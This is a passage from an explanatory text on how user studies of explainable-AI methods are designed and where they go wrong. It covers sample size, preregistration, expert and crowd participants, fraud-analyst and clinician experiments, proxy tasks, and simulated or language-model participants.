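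A study of over-reliance needs even more people, because it can only use decisions where the model is wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time, a person who makes 20 decisions sees only about four wrong predictions. To detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of wrong predictions that people accept, a study needs about 384 wrong predictions per group. That requires 96 people in each group, even if their answers are uncorrelated.

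The researcher could save money by showing more of the model's mistakes, as Palod and colleagues did when half of the answers they showed were wrong. But participants may notice that the model is often wrong and become more sceptical than real users would be. Reporting acceptance rates separately for right and wrong predictions helps readers estimate what would happen at the model's normal accuracy, though it can't remove the extra scepticism.

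A study can also need fewer participants if each person works both with and without explanations, because comparing people with themselves reduces the effect of differences in ability. However, someone who has seen the explanation for a case can no longer judge that case as if they hadn't, and someone who has learned from explanations may do better later without them. Singh and colleagues showed the same examples with all four methods, so a student who worked out the answer with one method could have reused it with another. They randomised the order of the questions, which spreads this problem evenly over the methods but may also make differences between them harder to detect.

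A better design uses two sets of cases, A and B. Half of the participants see explanations only for set A, and the other half see them only for set B. Half of each group should start with the cases that have explanations. If what people learn from the explanations carries over to cases without them, the study needs separate groups, one that sees explanations and one that never does.

The cases, like the participants, need to be a reasonable sample, and a large number of one can't make up for a poor sample of the other. In Shen and Huang's stricter experiment, the 200 images were reasonably varied, but all 1,000 answers given with heatmaps came from 42 people, about 24 each. Their statistical test compared images and didn't account for which person gave each answer, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger than their p-value implies.

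In very large samples, even differences too small to matter in practice can be statistically significant. With 10,000 independent answers per group, a difference of 1.3 points would reach significance, but few hospitals would redesign their software for it. This is another reason to decide in advance how large an improvement has to be to matter.

### Writing the plan down first

In a preregistered study, researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this for a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. Their main findings went against the common belief that people can use a model better when it is more transparent. Preregistration makes it harder to dismiss these findings as patterns the researchers found by searching through the data.

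A plan matters most when a study has many possible results. Singh and colleagues compared the new method with three others on three datasets and two tasks, for 18 comparisons in total. If the methods were all equally good and the comparisons independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. Chance could not explain their rankings, where six comparisons had p-values below 0.005, but it is a more serious concern when a paper reports a single success among many measures.

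For the study of fraud reviewers, the plan might state that:

- the main outcome is the average cost per 100 payments, and the main comparison is with reviewers who see the score alone;
- the explanation has to save at least 50 per 100 payments to count as worthwhile;
- 150 reviewers in each group will judge 40 payments each, and nobody will look at the results before all of them have finished;
- the analysis will leave out anyone who fails both attention checks, but nobody for being slow or often wrong;
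- all other comparisons, such as the effect on new reviewers, are exploratory.

The rule for excluding data is easy to overlook. In Shymanski and colleagues' chess experiment, exclusions removed more than two-fifths of the test attempts. When so much data is excluded, a researcher who chose the rule after seeing the results could change the conclusion without meaning to.

Researchers can still depart from the plan if they say so and explain why. Others also need the data to check the analysis. In the blog post *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins complains that most experimental papers in this area don't provide any. The Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes much of the research, strongly recommends sharing such material but doesn't require it.

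Researchers often have little incentive to run large, impartial studies of explanations. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps from 52 publications. In about half of the publications, the study was added to a paper about a technical innovation, so the researchers were often testing something they had just invented and hoped would work. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* adds that computer science often discourages large studies of existing methods, especially when the methods fail, because such papers contain nothing new.

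### How far the result applies

In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman reviewed 220 papers with user studies published between 2012 and 2022. Of these, 194 (88.2%) gave no reason for their sample size, although Peters and Carman accepted almost any reason, including a limited budget or the size of earlier studies. Among the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 (88.1%) did not report a power analysis, the kind of calculation shown above. Only 11 of the 220 papers described their research as preliminary or exploratory, which would have been a fair reason not to justify the sample size.

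They also found that 150 papers (68.2%) made claims about people or users in general, and that 127 of these did not justify their sample size. A single broad sentence counted as a general claim, even if the paper elsewhere limited its conclusions to the participants, so some of the 150 may only have been worded carelessly.

By subtraction, 67 of the 70 papers with restricted claims (96%) also gave no justification for their sample sizes, compared with 85% of the papers with general claims. Researchers who justified their sample sizes were thus more likely to generalise, perhaps because they felt entitled to. But Peters and Carman found no evidence that broader claims went with larger samples.

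A more recent review, *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025), covers more defects and analyses 607 papers on explainable AI that included user studies. Most of the studies were hard to reproduce, and most did not discuss their limitations, compare the explanation with a baseline or include a placebo. Their participants and settings also bore little resemblance to real users and situations. Suh and colleagues' search found only 128 papers that tested an explanation method on people. Given the 607 papers in the later review, that search probably missed many, although the two reviews did not cover the same literature.

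Pičulin and colleagues call for higher standards and more credit for good user studies. Papers could also word their claims more carefully, which requires no new experiments. In their abstract, Singh and colleagues claim that their method "enables users" to identify the more accurate of two networks and to trust a network's outputs more. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that 11 graduate students preferred the new explanations for correct predictions on two of three datasets and, on film reviews, were better at spotting a damaged model with the new explanations than with those from two of the three older methods.

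## Testing with the people who do the work

Murdoch and colleagues complained in 2019 that human studies of interpretation methods usually recruited a general audience through services like Mechanical Turk. Since then, researchers have run such studies with fraud analysts, hospital clinicians and, in the AlphaZero study, chess grandmasters. The obstacle to studying experts has mostly been time and money. Many expert studies have only a handful of participants, and two experiments with the same three fraud analysts led to different conclusions about the same explanations.

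### What experts change

Experts can use their knowledge of a field to spot a model's mistakes. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch et al., 2019 preprint) describes a model trained on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthma patients in the records had all received aggressive care, which lowered their risk of death below that of other patients. A doctor who saw asthma listed as a protective factor would suspect a mistake. A crowd worker might accept it, and a study of crowd workers would then make the explanation look less useful than it is.

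The same knowledge can make an explanation redundant. If a fraud analyst always checks whether the billing and shipping addresses match, an explanation that lists the address first adds nothing.

Experts also work under pressures that are hard to reproduce. The fraud analysts told researchers that managers often change their priorities, for example by asking for faster reviews around Black Friday. One analyst found the experiment much less stressful than normal work because there were fewer payments to review in the time available.

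The biggest drawback of these tests is the small number of participants. *Trust in Prediction Models* (Ooge and Verbert, 2021) studied four people from agriculture and food who had experience with predictive models. In sessions of 70 to 100 minutes, they explored forecasts of food prices and rated their trust at eight points. Although they had similar expertise, two trusted the model and two did not. One who trusted it assumed that the researchers were competent, while one who distrusted it wanted to know how they had built it. If the study had recruited only two of the four, it could have found either that experts trust the model or that they don't, depending on which two.

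Studies this small are still common. In *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026), three specialists tried an interface that displays several explanations of the same model side by side. They found it useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions, though the one without a background in explainable AI had trouble connecting the different kinds of explanation, a problem the next version could address. The claim about trust is only the specialists' opinion until someone counts how many wrong predictions they accept.

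### An experiment with too much fraud

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations on a fraud-detection system that an online retailer was already using. The system scores each payment, and analysts review those with uncertain scores. Three professional analysts judged 1,300 such payments from the past. They saw only the payment details for some, the details and the model's score for others, and the details, score and an explanation for the rest. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees, and each listed the six most influential features.

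| What the analysts saw | Payments | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Honest payments blocked | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

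The score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and the explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy. That recovery was not statistically significant. SHAP's lead over the score alone was 8.7 points, with a 95% margin of error of about nine. (The follow-up study describes the improvement as significant, which is a mistake.)

The researchers balanced this sample so that half of its payments were fraudulent. Among the payments that analysts review in practice, about 15% are fraudulent.

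### The same analysts, a more realistic test

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts, using payments the analysts had not seen. They restored the real rate of fraud and raised the sample to 500 payments in each of seven conditions. Analysts could now pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Two of the conditions used placebo explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

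The researchers also replaced accuracy with a measure of money, the percentage of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. They valued an honest sale at four times its price, because a satisfied customer comes back. Blocking an honest payment costs 0.8 times its price on average, since about half of customers find another way to pay and few leave for good. Approving a fraudulent one costs three times its price. So

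regret = (0.8 × value of honest payments blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all honest payments).

Suppose analysts review 100 payments of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. They lose $800 by blocking ten honest payments and $2,400 by approving eight frauds. Their regret is the total loss of $3,200 divided by a possible $34,000, or 9.4%. Approving everything would give a regret of 13.2%.

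| What the analysts saw | Regret | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Passed to a senior | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
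| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

This time the score made the analysts both faster and more accurate. About 22 of the 28 seconds it saved came from analysts passing fewer payments to a senior colleague, with the researchers counting each referral as ten minutes. None of the explanations did significantly better than the score alone on any measure, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed decisions. The placebo explanations did about as well as the real ones.

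Accuracy is a poor guide here because someone who approved every payment would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. The LIME condition had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret, although its differences from the other conditions could be due to chance.

The analysts liked the explanations anyway. They were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% of the time with LIME. They also rated the quality of the information much lower when the explanations were placebos. But these opinions had no visible effect on their results.

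The experiment was large enough to rule out a big improvement in accuracy, since 500 payments per condition give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven points. It is much less informative about fraud, because each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent payments, and a difference would have to be about 23 points to have the same chance of being detected. The analysts caught roughly ten points less fraud with the real explanations than with the score alone, but the study was too small to show whether that was a real harm or chance.

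The analysts also went through the conditions in a fixed order, starting with the details only and ending with the placebos, so some of the time saved with the score may be due to practice. Practice may also be why random features slowed them less than TreeSHAP, the first explanation they saw, though it can't explain why the later explanations slowed them down at all. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the end.

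In interviews, one analyst described working faster by giving up on explanations that made no sense, while another double-checked them. With only three people, one person's habit can shift the average a lot. These three were all the analysts available for this work, so the result is good evidence on the company's own question but weaker evidence about fraud analysts elsewhere.

### Which change made the difference?

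Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the realistic rate of fraud and the new measure help explain why their conclusions differ from the earlier ones. They changed several things at once, so the experiment can't isolate the cause, but the published error rates allow a rough check.

If the analysts in the first experiment had made errors at the same rates on a sample with 15% fraud and payments of equal value, their regret would have been 11.6% with the details only, 13.8% with the score, and between 11.5% and 12.4% with the explanations. The score would still look harmful, and the explanations would still seem to undo the harm. Rescoring the old decisions with the new method therefore doesn't produce the new conclusion. Either the analysts must have behaved differently, or one of the results was due to chance.

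The largest change between the experiments was in the group that saw the score without an explanation. Adding the score lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment and raised it by almost six in the second. The explanations looked useful in the first experiment mainly because this comparison group did so badly. The group judged only 200 payments, so chance could account for part of its poor result. The rate of fraud could also have affected behaviour, because analysts used to seeing mostly honest payments would approve too many in a sample that was half fraudulent. By the second experiment, the analysts had also gained practice. Repeating the score-only condition at both rates of fraud, with nothing else changed, would help separate these possibilities.

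The new measure did matter for judging the score, since a company that looked only at accuracy would have overestimated the model's value. Accuracy rose by almost six points, but regret fell by only 0.6 points because the gain came from blocking fewer honest payments, the cheaper kind of error.

### Clinicians and biased models

Medical studies can have the same problem with their comparison groups. Lundberg and colleagues (2018) gave five anaesthesiologists a system that predicted dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery and explained its predictions with SHAP. The doctors judged the risk better with the system than without it. As Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, nobody saw the predictions without the explanations, so the study provides no evidence that the explanations helped.

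*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) included that comparison in a much larger experiment, with 457 clinicians from 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one, which might, for instance, diagnose pneumonia because a patient was over 80. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-ray areas that had supposedly influenced the prediction.

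The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Predictions from | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heatmaps, which people had hoped would alert doctors to the model's bias, improved accuracy with the biased model by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This result is compatible with a modest benefit but rules out a full recovery of the accuracy lost to the bias, which would have required more than 11 points.

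On these averages, the predictions would do more good than harm if fewer than about a fifth of them were biased, or fewer than about a third when heatmaps were shown. The clinicians judged written cases in an online survey. On a ward, they could examine the patient or order another test, but they would have less time to study a heatmap.

Many medical papers don't test their explanations with the people who would use them. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) mapped 371 publications that used explainable AI on cancer scans and found that only 193 (52%) validated the explanations in any way. The most common method, used in 104 papers, relied on experts or users. Researchers often just asked medical users whether an explanation looked plausible, and few tested whether it improved the way clinicians work. A radiologist may approve of a heatmap that highlights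 a tumour even if the heatmap wouldn't help them find tumours they would otherwise miss.

The 52% figure is far higher than the 0.7% that Suh and colleagues found for human testing across explainable AI. The two are not directly comparable, because the 52% includes validation methods that involve no people and comes from a much narrower set of papers. Still, it suggests that medical researchers can find experts when they want to, though their studies are weaker in what they ask those experts to do.

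### When an easier task gives a different answer

Experts are expensive, so researchers often use a proxy task in place of the real one, such as predicting a model's output. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from such tasks carry over to making decisions.

Crowd workers saw photographs of 24 meals. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, classified each meal by whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of its nutrients. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, another 102 people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers with both kinds of explanation, and the rest saw either the answers without explanations or no AI answers.

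| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Trusted this version more | 58% | 42% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Judging the meals** | | |
| Trusted this version more | 35% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who had to predict the AI's answers trusted the photographs of similar meals more, while those who had to judge the meals themselves trusted the ingredient lists more. When the AI was wrong, people judging meals did much better with the photographs, yet most of them preferred the lists. The proxy task did not show this difference in performance. A designer who relied on either accuracy in the proxy task or ratings from the decision task would therefore have had no reason to choose the photographs.

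Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks differ in how much attention they require. People have to read an AI's explanation to predict its answer from it, but when judging a meal they can simply accept the answer. In a small follow-up consistent with this account, eleven people judged the meals while thinking aloud, which made them pay more attention, and eight preferred the similar meals, as participants in the proxy task had.

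The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. This is good evidence that a proxy can mislead, but it doesn't show that proxies usually do. Both tasks involved crowd workers with little at stake, so even the decision task was a stand-in for choosing what to eat. Explanations of either kind helped overall. People were right 74% of the time with them, compared with 68% with the AI's answers alone and 46% with no AI, though they would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every AI answer.

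Studies can recruit from the general public when the explanations are meant for ordinary users. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, recruited 166 people through Prolific to compare explanations of why software had classed an online review as fake. Such software is intended for ordinary shoppers, so the study didn't need specialists. Participants rated sentences written by a language model higher than highlighted words for understandability, trust and help with decisions, among other things. Because these are only ratings, Buçinca and colleagues' result is a reason to check whether the sentences help shoppers spot fake reviews. The study also found the sentences more persuasive, which would be a disadvantage whenever the software was wrong.

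### Simulated users

A cheaper substitute, described by Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, is to train a machine-learning model to do the participant's job. The researcher first builds a dataset in which each example contains exactly what a participant would see, such as a payment, its score and an explanation, together with the correct answer. The researcher then trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, repeats this for each kind of explanation, and compares the test scores.

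A higher score means the explanation contains information useful for the task, at least to that kind of learner. It doesn't predict how well people will do. Chen and colleagues tried the method on three tasks: predicting a model's output, working out whether raising one feature would raise the output, and detecting faulty training data. When the simulated users did significantly better with one explanation than another, people did too.

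Guo and colleagues proved that an ideal user who has the input and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation calculated from them. But a model that learns from 1,000 examples is far from ideal, so an explanation can help it make decisions by picking out six useful features from more than a hundred. An explanation might help a busy analyst in the same way.

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to the second fraud experiment. The table compares the simulated users' regret with the real analysts' regret.

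| | Simulated users | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| TreeSHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| LIME | 10.3% | 11.6% |

The differences within each column were not statistically significant. Martin and colleagues conclude that the simulation agrees with the human study, since neither found that any explanation beat the score alone. This is weak support. Two imprecise experiments can easily both find nothing, and the columns disagree about the most important comparison. The simulated users did better with TreeInterpreter than with the score alone, while the analysts did worse. (The analysts' figure for the score alone differs slightly from the original 8.9%, probably because of how the researchers processed the data.)

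The simulation also predicted individual decisions poorly. It was no better than the retailer's own fraud score at identifying which payments an analyst would call fraudulent. Martin and colleagues accept that it can't replace a user study, partly because analysts have outside knowledge and too little time to examine everything.

The simulation was more useful for suggesting a new design. With TreeInterpreter, the simulated users did almost as well when they saw only the score and the six listed features as when they also saw the full payment record (a regret of 7.2% versus 7.1%). With LIME, regret rose from 10.3% to 15.2% without the full record, possibly because LIME repeatedly lists the same features. Perhaps analysts could save time by reading only TreeInterpreter's list. Interviews cast doubt on this, because analysts consider nearly all the features relevant when a payment is honest.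 Still, the simulation had narrowed the question to one that a small human study could test.

### Language models as participants

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes replacing human evaluation with language models as unrealistic, because simulations leave out things like cognitive biases. Language models are tempting replacements for crowd workers because they can read the same instructions and answer in words, and the survey notes that early attempts had produced surprisingly human-like answers.

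The models have improved a lot since then, but ability is only part of the difficulty. Many failures in human studies happen because people are busy, bored or too willing to agree. A stronger language model might read every explanation carefully and catch errors that a tired analyst would miss, which would make it a worse stand-in. Researchers can ask a model to act tired, but they would need data from real analysts to check whether it behaves as tired analysts do.

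Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing games measured how much each tool helped an AI agent. If developers plan to have agents carry out their audits, this tests the tools on their intended users. The agent is a substitute only when someone uses the result to claim that human auditors would benefit too.

One reasonable check is to have language models repeat a finished human study that they could not have seen in training. The models should match the average human result, accept the same wrong predictions as people, and respond the same way to a placebo. Matching the average alone is not enough, since the simulated fraud analysts came close to that.

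### From simulation to field trial

A bank with ten possible explanations to show its fraud reviewers can't test them all on its staff. It makes sense to start with tests that take little effort and drop only the explanations that each test rules out.

Simulation might take a few days. If a simulated user can't learn anything useful from an explanation, even with plenty of training examples and several kinds of learner, the explanation is probably of little use for that task. The bank should be reluctant to drop an explanation over a small difference in scores, and shouldn't treat a good score as evidence that reviewers will benefit.

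A crowd study can rule out displays that people misread. If a quarter of participants think that red means "safe", the bank should fix the colours before testing the display with its reviewers. The bank should not drop an explanation just because lay people fail to catch fraud with it, since they lack the knowledge that might make it useful. To compare performance, the bank should have participants make decisions, not just predict the model's output or say which version they like.

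**A small expert study** comes next. It compares the remaining explanations, perhaps two, with the score alone and with a placebo. Reviewers judge past payments at the real rate of fraud and with their normal options. Even three reviewers can show that an explanation takes too long to read, that the outcome measure leaves out something important, or that a promised large benefit is missing. They can't rule out a benefit of two or three points. The order of the conditions should vary between reviewers, which it did not in the fraud experiments.

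**A field trial** gives some reviewers the explanation during their ordinary work, or shows it for randomly selected payments. It can show that the explanation doesn't save this bank money, even after the novelty has worn off and reviewers have had feedback on their mistakes. The fraud analysts said the experiment gave them no feedback, and they might have learned to use the explanations better with it.

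Some reviewer mistakes are hard to measure in live work. A bank eventually hears from the cardholder if a reviewer approves a fraudulent payment, but it may never find out whether a blocked payment was legitimate. It could phone the customers behind a random sample of blocked payments, which would cost far less than rolling out an explanation that slows down every review.
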